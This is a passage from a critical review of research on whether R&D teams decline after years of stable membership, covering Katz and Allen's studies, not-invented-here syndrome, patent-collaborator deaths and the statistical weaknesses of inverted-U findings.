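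They found no sign that the value levelled off or reversed in longer collaborations, which looks like evidence against an inverted U. But few of these pairs resembled a team that works together every day for years. The median pair had only one joint patent, and for nine in ten pairs, no more than three years separated the first joint application from the last. The test for a curve measured a collaboration's length from the first joint application to the death, which averaged almost seven years, so a pair who patented together once and then stopped working together could count as a seven-year collaboration.

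These losses show that a long-standing partner is hard to replace, but they don't show that the partnership was still improving or that old teams are good teams. Suppose two engineers have worked together for ten years and become so specialised that neither can finish a design alone. If one dies, the other will suffer badly, even if their joint work had been getting worse for years. We would expect this from Katz's account of narrowing roles.

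Death is also an extreme way to lose a colleague, because someone who changes teams can still be consulted. Baghai, Silva and Ye, in *Teams and Bankruptcy*, studied US inventors whose teams broke up when their employers went bankrupt. Inventors who had depended heavily on teams later produced fewer and less influential patents, so the harm is not limited to deaths. Former collaborators who moved to a new firm together became more productive. That fits the view that teams should stay together, but these inventors also gained new colleagues outside the team, which Katz might have recommended.

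How much a team loses when someone leaves also depends on who it is. Jaravel and colleagues found large losses when the dead inventor had earned at least as much as the survivor, but no significant loss when the dead inventor was in a lower earnings bracket. The estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that a team may lose much less when a junior member leaves than when a senior one does.

### Whether this contradicts an inverted U

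Performance can rise with tenure on average and still fall in the oldest teams. If each longevity band in Katz and Allen's data is given its midpoint as its age, and the oldest band about seven years, a straight line through the ratings of all fifty teams slopes downward. If there had been two long-stable teams instead of ten, rated just as poorly, the line would slope slightly upward. A positive average relationship between tenure and performance across many studies is therefore weak evidence about teams past five years, unless the studies included plenty of them.

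The kind of work also matters. Byron, Keem and colleagues (2022), in *Building Blocks of Idea Generation and Implementation in Teams*, pooled 134 field studies covering 11,353 teams and found that team tenure had a curved relation to creativity and innovation. Gonzalez-Mulé and colleagues, by contrast, reported a positive relation between tenure and performance in general. The two results are compatible if people doing familiar work benefit from stability for longer than people whose job is to invent things.

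Huckman and Staats point out that much of the research on familiarity concerns skilled but fairly routine tasks, such as surgery, auditing and flying, and that fresh perspectives may be more valuable than trust in R&D. They also accept that people who work together too long go stale in some settings. In professional basketball, familiarity reduced bad passes, but teams with too much of it made more errors, perhaps because opponents had learned to predict their moves.

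The best flight crews Hackman studied were in the Strategic Air Command, where they trained together to deliver nuclear weapons during the Cold War. He thought that people who must work in real time without mistakes should stay together for years. Such a crew mostly needs to carry out a known procedure perfectly, and it already has nearly all the information it needs. An R&D team may depend on a result that another laboratory published last month, which its members won't find by getting to know one another better.

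## The view that the fault is a bias against outside ideas, whatever the team's age

Some management researchers think the real problem is the attitude that individuals hold towards outside knowledge, which can arise in a team's first month as easily as in its tenth year. On this view, hearing about another laboratory's result does not help an engineer who has already decided that it can't be any good.

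*Containing the Not-Invented-Here Syndrome in external knowledge absorption and open innovation* (Hannen, Antons and colleagues, 2019) describes a case in German engineering that fits this view. The VDMA, an industry association with more than 3,100 member companies, wanted to try open innovation, which means looking outside a company for ideas and solutions. It posted six technical problems that its members had not solved and received nearly 20 proposals for each. Many were well thought out and feasible, but the companies adopted none of them, and their developers insisted on working out their own solutions. A loss of contact with outsiders can't explain this, because more than a hundred proposals had already arrived.

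Antons and Piller (2015) reviewed the research on the syndrome in *Opening the Black Box of "Not Invented Here"*. According to Hannen and colleagues, Antons and Piller complained that many studies mention the syndrome without defining it or examining it closely. In their own definition, an individual has a negative attitude to knowledge that has to cross a boundary, and this attitude produces a bias that leads the person to reject the knowledge or use it poorly. The boundary may be between disciplines, organisations, departments or places. For a chemist on a fibre team, outside knowledge could be a physicist's paper, a suggestion from marketing or a test result from the company's own laboratory abroad.

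This definition does not refer to teams or time. Katz and Allen used contact with outsiders as a stand-in for the attitude, while Antons and Piller want researchers to measure the attitude itself. In *Not Invented Here*, a lecture on their joint work, Piller (2021) divides the bias into two errors, underestimating how useful outside knowledge would be and overestimating what it would cost to use. So a rejection is biased only if the person made one of these errors, which is much harder to establish than the rejection itself.

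### What the attitude does for the person who holds it

Antons and Piller list five functions that the attitude can serve, and Piller connects each with a well-known bias:

| Function | What the person gains | Bias that goes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Ego-defensive | A secure sense of being competent | Expecting one's own ideas to succeed, and blaming circumstances when they fail |
| Social-adjustive | Protection for the standing of one's group | Rating the group's ideas above those of outsiders |
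| Utilitarian | The rewards of having had the idea | Overvaluing something because one already owns it |
| Knowledge | An orderly picture of a confusing field | Looking for evidence that confirms what one believes |
| Value-expressive | A chance to affirm one's values | Preferring to do nothing, so that outside initiatives peter out |

The ego-defensive function is the easiest to recognise. In Piller's lecture, a company insider imagines an engineer wondering why he should ask others to solve his problems when that "would just prove that I'm too stupid". Hannen and colleagues illustrate the social-adjustive function with a carmaker's combustion-engine designers, who see electric motors as a threat to them as a group.

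Lifshitz-Assaf (2018) observed this at NASA, where managers had begun posting research problems for outsiders to solve. Some R&D professionals tried to preserve their identity as problem solvers and did not adopt the outside solutions. Others came to see their work differently and adapted. They all worked for the same agency, which suggests that how individuals see themselves matters.

The value-expressive function is less convincing. Hannen and colleagues give the example of an environmentalist who rejects an idea because it involves a potentially toxic material. She would presumably reject the same idea from a teammate, so her objection has little to do with its source. With five functions to choose from, a researcher can also find a motive for almost any refusal after the fact.

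### How researchers measure the attitude

People may not know that they look down on outside knowledge, or may not admit it. Antons, Declerck and colleagues (2017) therefore developed implicit measures as well as explicit ones in *Assessing the Not-Invented-Here Syndrome*. An implicit test times how quickly someone pairs a category with good or bad words, on the theory that response speed is hard to fake.

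Hannen and colleagues used a questionnaire with six pairs of opposites, such as "relevant" and "irrelevant". While developing it, they tested it on attitudes to two fields of knowledge, management and mechanical engineering. Its scores correlated at 0.44 with those from an implicit test, which is harder to fake, and at about 0.6 with two other explicit measures. The questionnaire and the implicit test therefore overlap in what they measure, but they are far from interchangeable.

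Most engineers in these surveys do not seem very hostile to outside ideas. On seven-point scales where higher scores are more negative, Hannen and colleagues found an average of 2.23 across 565 projects, and only 56 projects scored well above the neutral point of four. They chose projects that already involved an outside partner, which would lower the average. But Burcharth, Knudsen and Søndergaard (2014) did not select for such projects in their survey of 331 Danish manufacturers, and still found an average of only 2.8. If these answers are honest, a minority of people have the syndrome rather strongly, and a laboratory's average could hide it.

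### Loyalty to the company, and time

If time on a team does not create the attitude, the way a company turns recruits into members of a cohesive body might. Burcharth and Fosfuri (2015) studied this in a survey of 169 small and medium-sized Danish firms, which asked respondents two questions about their colleagues' attitudes to outside knowledge. Employees rejected outside knowledge more strongly in firms with more institutionalised ways of socialising newcomers. Hannen and colleagues explain that these practices build a strong company identity, and with it an inflated opinion of what the company knows.

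A company might also train its recruits thoroughly because it is already proud, so the training may not cause the pride. The survey relies on someone's impression of a whole workforce. Still, if companies teach the attitude, a new team could have it from its first day.

The link was weaker in firms with highly specialised knowledge, although the folk explanation among engineers is pride in a speciality. Hannen and colleagues suggest that less specialised firms feel more rivalry with outsiders. A firm whose work is similar to that of other firms may have more reason to claim that its own is better.

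Company loyalty cannot explain Katz and Allen's result, because all fifty teams worked in one company's laboratory and presumably went through much the same induction. If the company had taught them all to distrust outsiders, the long-stable teams should have talked to academics and consultants about as much as the others did. They talked to them less, so the cause must be something that varied between teams.

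Hannen and colleagues included work experience in their survey analysis because of Katz and Allen's findings, but the not-invented-here attitude had a correlation of only −0.01 with total years of work and 0.00 with age. These figures count against the idea that a long career is enough to make an engineer closed-minded. They did not ask how long people had been on their teams, so group longevity could still matter.

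Piller's lecture includes a case in which newer employees may have been more open to outsiders' ideas, which hints that tenure matters. Union Investment, a German asset manager with more than 2,500 employees, wanted an online platform where sales staff at partner banks could propose new services. Piller's team asked employees whom they went to with new ideas and what they thought of the plan. About 26% had few contacts inside the company but saw the platform as an opportunity, and Piller describes them as new to the company. The largest group, almost 32%, were well connected and unconvinced.

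The company stopped the launch and put a board member who had criticised the plan in charge of it. The platform eventually collected more than 250 worked-out ideas. The evidence is one success story told by a consultant on the project, but giving a critic the credit is sensible to try if pride is part of the problem.

### Changing the attitude or working around it

Hannen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of countermeasure. A direct one tries to change the attitude or stop it from forming, for example by telling staff about projects that succeeded with outside help. An indirect one tries only to limit the attitude's effect on decisions. They argue that indirect measures deserve more attention because changing attitudes is slow and expensive.

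To find out what companies do about the syndrome, the researchers interviewed 32 R&D professionals and held three six-hour meetings with senior managers from six large German companies. Every interviewee remembered at least one occasion when the syndrome had done damage, usually by delaying a project or getting it cancelled. The researchers identified 13 countermeasures, ten of which they classified as direct. All 32 interviewees mentioned more contact between the people on a project, though many considered such meetings superficial. Twenty-seven mentioned a more open climate for innovation, 24 trying to persuade people, and nine moving staff between teams.

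The three indirect measures were less common. Fourteen people mentioned asking outsiders to critically review a project, 12 mentioned appointing go-betweens to promote outside knowledge, a job much like the gatekeeper's, and five mentioned controlling information about where an idea came from. One manager said that when a source was likely to cause conflict, he held back some details until later.

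The interviews show what managers do, but very little about whether it works. For direct measures, Hannen and colleagues draw on earlier surveys. Herzog and Leker (2010) compared 109 employees in three business units of a large chemical company. Those in units with an open innovation culture had an average attitude score of 2.42, against 3.7 in units with a closed one, a large gap of more than one standard deviation. But employees weren't randomly assigned to units, and open-minded chemists may have asked to work in the open ones.

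Burcharth, Knudsen and Søndergaard found that Danish manufacturers that gave more professional training had slightly less negative attitudes. The correlation was −0.127, so training accounted for less than 2% of the variation in attitudes between firms. Training may have helped more indirectly, because in firms that offered it, negative attitudes were less of a barrier to adopting practices that bring in outside knowledge.

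Hannen and colleagues themselves tested one indirect countermeasure, perspective taking, which is the habit of trying to see a project as the outside partner sees it. They emailed 5,000 R&D professionals who had submitted solutions through an open innovation intermediary, and 565 gave usable answers. Each respondent described a recent project with an outside partner and rated the partner's information, how far they had used it, how often they had taken the partner's point of view and how successful the project had been.

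People with more negative attitudes made less use of what the partner told them. Those whose attitudes were one standard deviation more negative scored about 0.3 points lower on the seven-point scale for using outside knowledge. Projects where people used less outside knowledge were also less successful. The link between attitude and knowledge use was weaker among people who did more perspective taking. The estimated effect of the attitude on project success through lower use of knowledge was −0.097 among people who did little perspective taking and −0.056 among those who did a lot.

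Hannen and colleagues say that perspective taking brings people with the syndrome up to a level comparable with people who do not have it. Their regression roughly supports this. If someone's attitude is one standard deviation more negative than average, their predicted use of outside knowledge falls by 0.338 standard deviations. If they are also one standard deviation better than average at perspective taking, that raises their predicted use by 0.256 and weakens the effect of the attitude by another 0.090, which brings them back to about average. But only the 0.090 is debiasing in the sense that Hannen and colleagues mean, because the 0.256 was associated with perspective taking even among people whose attitude was average.

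The attitude score is a bigger problem. It came from asking people how they would evaluate the information they had received from their partner. If the partner sent careless data, a fair engineer would rate it low in quality and make little use of it, and the project would suffer. A biased engineer who ignored good data would produce the same correlations. The fair engineer might also have put less effort into seeing things from that partner's side.

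The results offer some evidence that this happened in at least some cases. If prejudice harms projects by keeping useful knowledge out, the use of that knowledge should explain most of the link between attitude and success, but it explained only about a quarter (0.077 out of roughly 0.30). Bad partners would explain much of the rest, because they can make a project fail in many ways. Hannen and colleagues acknowledge that their study is correlational and call for field experiments, which could train some engineers in perspective taking and compare them with untrained engineers.

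### Managers who prefer ideas from outside

The view that companies have a general prejudice against outside knowledge also has to account for the money they spend on consultants. Menon and Pfeffer (2003), in *Valuing Internal vs. External Knowledge*, describe two companies whose managers valued ideas more when they came from outside the company.

Fresh Choice, an American chain of 51 salad-buffet restaurants, admired a four-restaurant competitor called Zoopa. It imitated Zoopa's lively interiors and based a staff programme largely on Zoopa's training materials. In 1997 it bought Zoopa, partly for the ideas of the people who ran it. Fresh Choice's executives then lost interest in those ideas and concentrated on cutting costs. Within three months, all three general managers who came with Zoopa had left.

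At Xerox, by contrast, managers rejected an idea from inside the company and then took an interest in a similar one from outside. Scientists at the company's research centre in Palo Alto developed Documents.com, a web service for printing, summarising and translating documents. Xerox managers called it an "ugly baby", and by 1999 they had cut off its funding. When a start-up named Impresse offered something similar, Xerox sent two managers to find out whether to partner with the firm or even buy it.

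Menon and Pfeffer offer two explanations. The first is that using a colleague's idea helps someone who is competing with you for promotion, whereas learning from another company makes you look enterprising. The second is that insiders can see all the faults in an idea developed within their company, but see an outside idea only as a finished product. To test the first explanation, they asked 110 business students to imagine running a hotel chain in which two managers had achieved similar results, one by copying a service from another hotel in the chain and the other by copying a competitor. The students gave the manager who had copied the competitor an average bonus of $57.10, against $42.31 for the other, and rated him as more creative and more competent.

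In later studies, reported in *Tainted Knowledge vs. Tempting Knowledge*, Menon, Thompson and Choi (2006) found that when a rival seemed more threatening, people avoided the rival's knowledge more if the rival was internal, but pursued it more if the rival was external. Both tendencies weakened when people had a chance to affirm their own worth. Chicago Booth's summary adds that this reassurance made people less motivated to look for ideas outside. A manager who tries to cure the syndrome by making engineers feel secure could therefore make them more willing to use their colleagues' ideas but less interested in ideas from outside the company.

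Antons and Piller could reply that Documents.com counts as outside knowledge under their definition, because Xerox's decision-makers belonged to different departments from the scientists and many worked on the other side of the country. But this does not explain why Xerox was interested in Impresse, which lay across a wider boundary, or why the executives at Fresh Choice lost interest after the purchase had removed a boundary. In both cases, who stood to gain from an idea seems to explain the level of interest better than how distant its source was.

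Menon and Pfeffer call their research exploratory, and other evidence conflicts with it. According to Hannen and colleagues, Hussinger and Wastyn's *In Search for the Not-Invented-Here Syndrome* found that people inside a firm were especially likely to resist knowledge from competitors. Perhaps the results differ because of who has to use the idea. An executive who copies a competitor looks alert, but the engineers who must carry out the decision may take it to mean that their own design was not good enough.

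Hong, Venkataramani and Yang (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Endorsing External Ideas*, ask why managers sometimes welcome outside ideas and sometimes resist them. They describe managers as weighing the advantage an idea might give over competitors against worries about whether it is compatible with the organisation. Those worries may be reasonable.

### Telling a biased rejection from a sound one

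Suppose an outside process has a 60% chance of working at a fibre plant, would save €500,000 if it worked, and would cost €350,000 to adapt. The expected saving is €300,000, so the plant should refuse. An engineer who refuses because she thinks outsiders are incompetent makes the right decision for a bad reason. We can't tell from her refusal whether she is biased, and we couldn't tell by counting refusals across a company either.

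Even a rate of zero, as at the VDMA, is ambiguous. If each proposal had its own strengths and faults, at least a few out of more than a hundred should have suited somebody, so the blanket refusal is suspicious. But a single shared obstacle, such as a dispute over who would own the resulting patents, could also block every proposal. Fresh Choice's managers may also have changed their minds about Zoopa for reasons other than bias. After the purchase, they discovered that Zoopa had high food costs and wasted a lot, which they could not have seen as competitors.

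Chesbrough and Bez (2026), in *How to Make Open Innovation Work Better?*, study the problem at Telefónica, a Spanish telecommunications company. It had invested in some 400 start-ups, but very few of its business units would work with them. Chesbrough and Bez concluded from 27 interviews with 11 people that the units lacked information about whether the start-ups were useful and would survive. One unit hesitated for 18 months over a Spanish AI company, then signed a contract after Vodafone had signed one. Telefónica now refers neglected start-ups to other telecommunications companies and reports the results to its own units.

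Chesbrough and Bez call this a cure for not-invented-here syndrome, but much of the behaviour they describe looks sound. A manager who won't rely on a firm that may be gone in six months for a demanding project, and who reconsiders when the firm gains a large customer, is responding to evidence. Another manager said he had already committed his resources to similar technology. Some managers hesitated out of self-interest rather than prejudice, because they would be blamed if an unknown start-up failed but not for choosing Microsoft. More information would help with doubts about a firm's survival, and less personal blame would help with the fear of backing a start-up, even if managers thought no better of outsiders.

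One sign of bias is therefore that a team keeps rejecting an idea despite new evidence. Another is that it rejects the idea before examining it. An interviewee told Hannen and colleagues that young engineers who present unfamiliar technology are told "we've never done it that way and it'll never work out".

A cleaner test would give the same proposal to two similar groups of engineers and tell only one of them that it came from outside. The managers who withhold an idea's source already do part of this, but they have no comparison group. A difference between the two groups' judgements would show that the source affects them. That effect could be justified, depending on the source's record. Allen's work on shared coding schemes gives engineers a fair reason to expect more trouble from an outside solution, so rating it slightly lower might be accurate. It would be a bias only if engineers lowered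 their ratings by more than the extra trouble turned out to warrant.

Companies could also look at the ideas they accepted. If a team holds outside ideas to a higher standard, the outside ideas it barely accepts should do better than the inside ideas it barely accepts. Allen's 1966 data weakly suggest that his teams were instead too willing to use outside ideas, but a team that looks outside because it lacks knowledge may have no decent ideas of its own to compare with outside ones.

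## Does performance fall in long-stable teams in other studies?

Before Katz and Allen went to the fibre and urethane laboratory, three studies had already linked long membership to poor performance. Each found an inverted U, in which performance at first rises with group longevity and later falls. They disagreed about when the fall begins:

| Study | Groups | Group longevity at the peak |
|---|---|---|
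| Shepard (1956) | A small number of R&D groups | About 16 months |
| Pelz and Andrews (1966) | 83 groups in industry and government | Just under four years, or four to five |
| Smith (1970) | 49 groups in an oil firm's laboratory | Three to four years |

The two figures for Pelz and Andrews describe the same result. In April 1980 Katz and Allen put the peak at four or five years, and in December Katz put it slightly below four. The difference matters mainly because Katz and Allen used five years as their cut-off, partly on the grounds that groups past five years had done poorly in the earlier studies. If the April figure is right, a five-year-old group in Pelz and Andrews's sample was at or near its best.

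### Where the peak is

If a team has a group longevity of three years, Shepard's result implies that its performance has been falling for 20 months, Smith's that it is just reaching its peak, and Pelz and Andrews's that it will improve for another year or two. A manager deciding when to bring in someone new would reach a different answer from each study, so five years can't be a general law about how long teams stay good.

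The studies may disagree mainly because a peak is hard to locate. In the fibre laboratory, the average ratings of the three middle bands differed by at most 0.07 points, while each average had a standard error of about 0.2. Chance could easily have decided which band scored highest, so another thirty teams from the same laboratory might have peaked at two years or at four. Smith had about as many groups as Katz and Allen, so his peak is probably no more precise. The results of Smith, Pelz and Andrews, and Katz and Allen all fit a plateau from the second year to about the fifth. Shepard's peak is slightly too early to fit, but he had few groups.

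Chance can also produce a peak where none exists. If a researcher sorts groups into five bands and longevity makes no difference, the highest average performance will fall in one of the three middle bands three times in five. Three independent studies would all show such a peak about one time in five. A convincing inverted U also requires the oldest groups to do clearly worse than the middle ones, which is less likely to happen by chance.

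Different kinds of group could also really peak at different times. Katz and Allen say in a footnote that it is unclear whether the earlier studies covered project teams or functional groups, and they presume a mixture. They expected functional groups to stay fresh for longer, so if Pelz and Andrews studied many of them, that might explain their later peak.

According to Cohen's (1991) critical review of this research, *Size, Age and Productivity of Scientific and Technical Research Groups*, Wells and Pelz, who analysed the Pelz and Andrews groups, identified them by looking through the organisation charts of industrial and government laboratories for scientists and engineers who reported to the same chief. These people may never have worked on anything together. A member's years in the group could therefore be only years of sharing a boss, which would not produce much of the collective routine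 that Katz describes.

Cohen also doubts that there was a peak. Colleagues scored each person's scientific contribution and overall usefulness. Wells and Pelz averaged these scores for each group, then adjusted the averages for members' ages, the proportion with doctorates and several other factors. Scientific contribution fell slightly as groups got older. Usefulness also fell, but not significantly, and it zigzagged. Cohen suspects that the search for an optimum in that zigzag was "hot pursuit of a statistical fluctuation".

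His objection to the peak is good, because Wells and Pelz offered no statistical test of it. But the adjustment he criticizes may have hidden part of a real decline. Older groups usually have older members (the correlation in the fibre laboratory was 0.47), so adjusting for members' ages can also remove some of the decline associated with the group's age. The remaining decline was small. A chart in lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare shows the Pelz and Andrews averages on a scale from the 40th to the 55th percentile.

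The early rise is easier to believe than the later fall. Gabarro, whose 1977 research Katz cites, found that most working relationships settled after about eighteen months and changed little afterwards. Ratings in the fibre laboratory stopped rising at around the same point, and because Gabarro studied relationships rather than performance, his finding is independent support for the early rise. The only comparable reason to expect a fall in the fifth year is the rough estimate of how quickly technical knowledge goes out of date.

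### Katz's follow-up in ten companies

None of the ten long-stable teams in the fibre laboratory had an above-average rating. In *The Influence of Group Longevity on Project Member Responses*, Katz (1983) wanted to know whether such teams could ever do well and, if so, what their managers did differently. He surveyed more than 2,000 people in 185 project teams at ten large American companies. He analysed only the 71 teams whose members all reported to one project manager, because he planned to average each team's opinions of its manager.

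These teams had between 3 and 22 professional members. Their group longevity ranged from a few months to almost 20 years, with a mean of 4.5 years. Using the same cut-offs as before, Katz classified 22 as low in longevity (under 1.5 years), 24 as moderate and 25 as high (five years or more). More than a third were long-stable, compared with a fifth in the fibre laboratory.

Many of the long-stable teams did just as well as the others, and the range of performance was about the same in all three categories. A year earlier, in his 1982 article, Katz gave preliminary results from more than 200 project groups in twelve organisations. About fifty of the groups were long-stable, and he said that managers had judged many of these to be high performers.

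The long-stable teams in the fibre laboratory may have done badly for reasons specific to that laboratory. It was a single site, with one set of policies and a few related technologies, and Katz says that a different organisational climate, promotion system or market might have produced a different trend. The people on those teams also seem to have been as able as anyone else. Over the five years after the study, 13% of the engineers from long-stable teams became laboratory supervisors or managers, against 15% of those from teams of medium longevity. When the company later introduced a promotion ladder for technical achievement, it promoted 19% of the engineers from long-stable teams and 12% of the others. If capable engineers were doing mediocre work there, the cause could have been something that a better-run laboratory would avoid.

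### What went with good performance

Members rated how challenging their work was, using an adapted version of the Job Diagnostic Survey, a standard questionnaire. Its topics included autonomy, the variety of skills required, the need for creative thought, and the work's significance to the company, the profession and society. Members also rated their manager on 13 points, including technical competence, outside contacts, handling of conflict, success in getting resources, and feedback.

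Across all 71 teams, neither set of ratings was strongly related to performance, except for how well the manager set goals. Other relationships appeared only when Katz separated the teams by longevity. Among teams with a longevity below five years, those with more challenging work performed better. Among long-stable teams, this advantage disappeared, and those whose members reported more autonomy and more varied work performed significantly worse. Almost all of the 13 points about the manager's behaviour were associated with good performance in long-stable teams, but few were in younger ones. Only goal-setting was consistently associated with performance at every stage.

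Katz explains this with an idea from the leadership researcher Steven Kerr, that a leader should supply whatever the work situation lacks. Interesting work can motivate people by itself, so a manager who also tries to motivate them adds little. But Katz thinks members of a long-stable team no longer respond to interesting work, so they depend on the manager to challenge them.

The preliminary results suggested that managers who shared decisions most with their teams were significantly less effective with long-stable teams. Katz therefore recommended direction and control for any team with a group longevity of five years or more. He advised upper management to give the project manager plenty of freedom, but said the project manager should be "tight-fisted" with the team. If a manager who did well with a young team can't change style as it ages, Katz thinks the company may need to find another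 manager.

These correlations come from 25 teams, so they must reach about 0.4 to be significant at the 5% level, and Katz tested a great many of them. Success may also lead a team's members to think well of their manager, but that should happen in young teams too, and there members' opinions of the manager had little connection with performance. The result on autonomy could also arise because higher managers leave alone a long-stable team that they no longer consider important. Its members would then report a lot of autonomy, but tighter control would not make the team important again.

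### An avoidable decline or a hidden one

The simplest interpretation of the results from the 71 teams is that long-stable teams can avoid the decline under an active manager, and that the fibre laboratory happened to lack such managers or didn't give them authority.

But Katz had changed his measure of performance. In the fibre laboratory, managers rated each team from very low to very high. In the ten companies, they rated on a five-point scale whether each team performed above, at or below the level they expected. An average of between four and five managers rated each team, and they agreed well within each company (the reliability ranged from 0.74 to 0.93). But because they rated teams against their own expectations, their ratings could hide a decline even if they agreed perfectly.

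Suppose one team in the fibre laboratory is three years old and regularly earns a rating of 5 out of 7, while another is nine years old and regularly earns a 4. A manager who knows both teams would say that each is doing as well as he expects, so his answers would not show the gap between them. This would happen even if he didn't know the teams' ages, because he bases his expectations on how each team usually performs. A long-stable team that Katz counted as a high performer might therefore be a mediocre team having a good year.

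There is some evidence for this in the young teams. Nearly everyone in this literature agrees that new teams need time to become effective, including people such as Hackman who think the later decline is a myth. Yet in the ten companies, the performance of new teams had about the same range as that of other teams. Perhaps managers expected little of new teams and rated them against that low expectation. If the new measure hid the weakness of new teams, it could also have hidden a weakness in old ones. Comparing ranges is also crude, because a range depends only on the best and worst team in each category, and two categories with the same range can have quite different averages.

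The expectations measure is still useful for judging how fast teams decline. Katz and Allen's fitted curve drops from 4.6 at five years to 3.4 at ten, about a quarter of a point every year. A team on that path would keep disappointing managers who judged it by its recent record, so long-stable teams should have clustered at the bottom of the scale, but many did not. The results from the 71 teams are therefore evidence against a decline that continues year after year. Both these results and the raw averages from the fibre laboratory are compatible with teams dropping to a lower level at some point and staying there.

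### A failed replication and a duplicate

Allen, one of the two men who made the finding famous, also later cast doubt on it. *Project team aging* (Allen, 1987) reported what its subtitle calls "a failure to replicate". This doesn't prove the original finding false. Longevity accounted for at most a fifth of the variation between teams in the fibre laboratory, and a sample of a few dozen could easily miss an effect that size. But Allen had no obvious reason to want this outcome, and anyone who cites the 1982 paper as settled should mention the 1987 one too.

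The lecture slides include charts labelled "45 Chemical Industry Projects", which show smoothed performance and communication outside the team both falling in older teams. These are probably charts of the fibre laboratory. An earlier set of the slides on MIT OpenCourseWare has the same charts and lists only one reference, Katz and Allen's 1982 paper on fifty groups. The label fits, since fibres and urethane are products of the chemical industry, and the charts may leave out five of the fifty teams. Counting them as a successful replication would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

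### The test on 68,933 teams

*The curvilinear relationship between team familiarity and team innovation* (Xie, Ji and colleagues, 2018) is by far the largest study to report an inverted U. Xie and colleagues analysed 68,933 R&D teams in electrical engineering and found that moderately familiar teams were the most innovative. They had predicted this from research on habitual routines, and their reasoning is close to Katz's argument that teams come to value their routines for their own sake.

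With 68,933 teams, the curve is unlikely to be a fluke, but even a tiny effect would be statistically significant. A correlation of 0.0075 would be significant at the 5% level, yet it would account for less than one ten-thousandth of the variation in innovation. The result could therefore be real but too small for any manager to notice. In the fibre laboratory, by contrast, the difference was large but there were very few teams.

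Large-sample studies usually test for an inverted U by adding the square of familiarity to the regression and checking whether its coefficient is negative. But a curve that rises steeply and then levels off without falling will often pass that test too. Xie and colleagues cite a stricter test by Lind and Mehlum, which requires the curve to be rising at the low end of the data and falling at the high end. In a study that passes this stricter test, the most familiar teams are past the peak.

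Even so, the peak can't be converted into years of group longevity. Five engineers who start their fourth project together as a new team are highly familiar with one another on the first day, when their group longevity is zero. A team that has kept the same members for eight years on one long project has high longevity but low familiarity, if the researcher measures familiarity by counting completed projects. Xie and colleagues seem to have measured innovation through patents, since they draw on the literature about using patent citations to do so. If their teams are sets of co-inventors, many will have had much looser ties than an industrial project group.

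The patent evidence also conflicts. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell found no such downturn in longer collaborations, but they measured only what the surviving partners lost when a collaborator died.

Xie and colleagues also found that the shape of the curve can depend on how much a team learns from outsiders. If Katz is right, highly familiar teams should do less badly when they keep learning from outsiders. The opposite effect would count against his explanation, because it would suggest that familiar teams find outside knowledge harder to use even when they get it.

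### Research groups in universities

Academic groups show no clear decline in performance as they age. Stankiewicz, whose 1979 results Cohen summarises, studied 172 randomly selected Swedish research groups in natural science and technology. He measured papers published per scientist in each group, counting doctoral students but not technicians as scientists. Group size and age together accounted for 4% of the variation in papers per scientist, and for even less after he controlled for other group characteristics.

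This is weaker evidence against a decline than it looks, because Stankiewicz measured a group's age from the year it was formed. A professor may have run a laboratory for 25 years while doctoral students joined and left every four or five, so its group longevity could easily be under five years. If turnover keeps a team fresh, as Katz believes, old academic groups of this kind should do well.

Wispé came closer to measuring stable membership in a study of the output of 977 psychologists in 28 American university departments. For the 1960s, he compared output with turnover, which he defined as the number of people who joined a department plus the number who left, so a department with little turnover had long-standing members. Turnover and productivity were unrelated. But members of a psychology department have their own projects, often on different subjects, so a psychologist does not usually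 go stale because their colleagues stay the same.

Cohen concludes from these studies that there is no reliable evidence for an optimal group age, and that managers who act on simple ideas about one will probably do more harm than good. This is a sound warning against a fixed five-year rule, but it is too broad as a conclusion about group longevity. Cohen reviewed only three studies of group age, and he writes that he knows of no study comparing different measures of it, such as members' ages and their average time in the group. Katz and Allen had made such a comparison in 1980. Among their teams of 2.5 years or more, time on the team correlated negatively with performance when they held members' ages constant (−0.28), while age had almost no correlation with performance when they held time on the team constant (−0.08).

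Cohen prefers to count papers because subjective ratings agree poorly with one another and with objective measures of output. Katz and Allen's managers did agree with one another, but they may have shared prejudices. But a group can publish as much as ever while repeating itself. If older teams mostly repeat their early successes, as *Freshness, Persistence and Success* argues, the decline would barely show in Stankiewicz's figures. Cohen acknowledges that paper counts would also be a strange way to judge an industrial laboratory, because its purpose is to produce profitable knowledge and patents.

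### What recent research adds

Xie and colleagues found their curve in innovation, as Byron and colleagues did in their meta-analysis. That adds some support to the idea that long membership harms a team's inventiveness before it harms its performance on familiar work. The fibre laboratory doesn't fit perfectly, because ratings there fell with longevity in technical service as well as in research, but those ratings mixed innovativeness with schedule and budget.

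Researchers still know little about how any one team changes as it ages. *Missing Team Dynamics?* (2025), a review in the *Journal of Management*, says that theories of teams have long emphasised change over time but that empirical research has not kept up. Katz made a similar complaint in 1980, but in the ten companies he again compared different teams at a single time. The two studies could have given different results even if teams aged in the same way in both, provided the fibre laboratory tended to break up its best teams and the ten companies tended to break up their failures.

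## Is lost contact the cause of the decline?

If long-stable teams do worse, it may be because they have lost touch with people who could help them. But a dull project could reduce both a team's outside contact and its performance, and people may stop calling a team that does poor work. Katz and Allen's data from the fibre laboratory can help address this question because they include conversation logs and managers' ratings for the same fifty teams. The results fit the lost-contact explanation, but they also fit several others, and the samples were too small to choose between them.

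### Age and years with the company

Engineers on a long-stable team are usually older than other engineers and have been with the company longer. Perhaps their knowledge was out of date and it made no difference who they worked with. Katz and Allen checked this with partial correlations, which estimate how closely two things go together among teams that are alike in some third respect. They used the 30 teams with a group longevity of at least 2.5 years:

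| Average for the team's members | Correlation with rating | Controlling for time on the team | Controlling for age | Controlling for time at the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the team | −0.39 | | −0.28 | −0.33 |
| Age | −0.28 | −0.08 | | −0.19 |
| Time at the company | −0.23 | 0.20 | −0.05 | |

Time on the team again matters more than age, and among teams of similar longevity, the correlation between time at the company and performance becomes positive. Katz and Allen suggest that teams of long-serving employees may do somewhat better if the company doesn't keep them on one team for too long, but a correlation of 0.20 across 30 teams could easily be chance. In December, Katz controlled for age and company tenure together, using all 50 teams. Adding group longevity still significantly improved the prediction of ratings, but adding age or company tenure did not once he had included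 the other two measures.

Age is therefore not a very promising rival explanation, but these figures are imprecise. With 30 teams, a correlation of −0.39 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.66 to −0.03, so time on the team could account for anywhere from almost none to over 40% of the variation in ratings among these teams. The raw correlations for time on the team and for age are also too close to distinguish reliably in a sample of 30. Katz and Allen's significance levels are consistent with a one-sided test, which checks only for a decline. On the more usual two-sided test, the correlation of −0.28 that remains after controlling for age would not be significant even at the 10% level.

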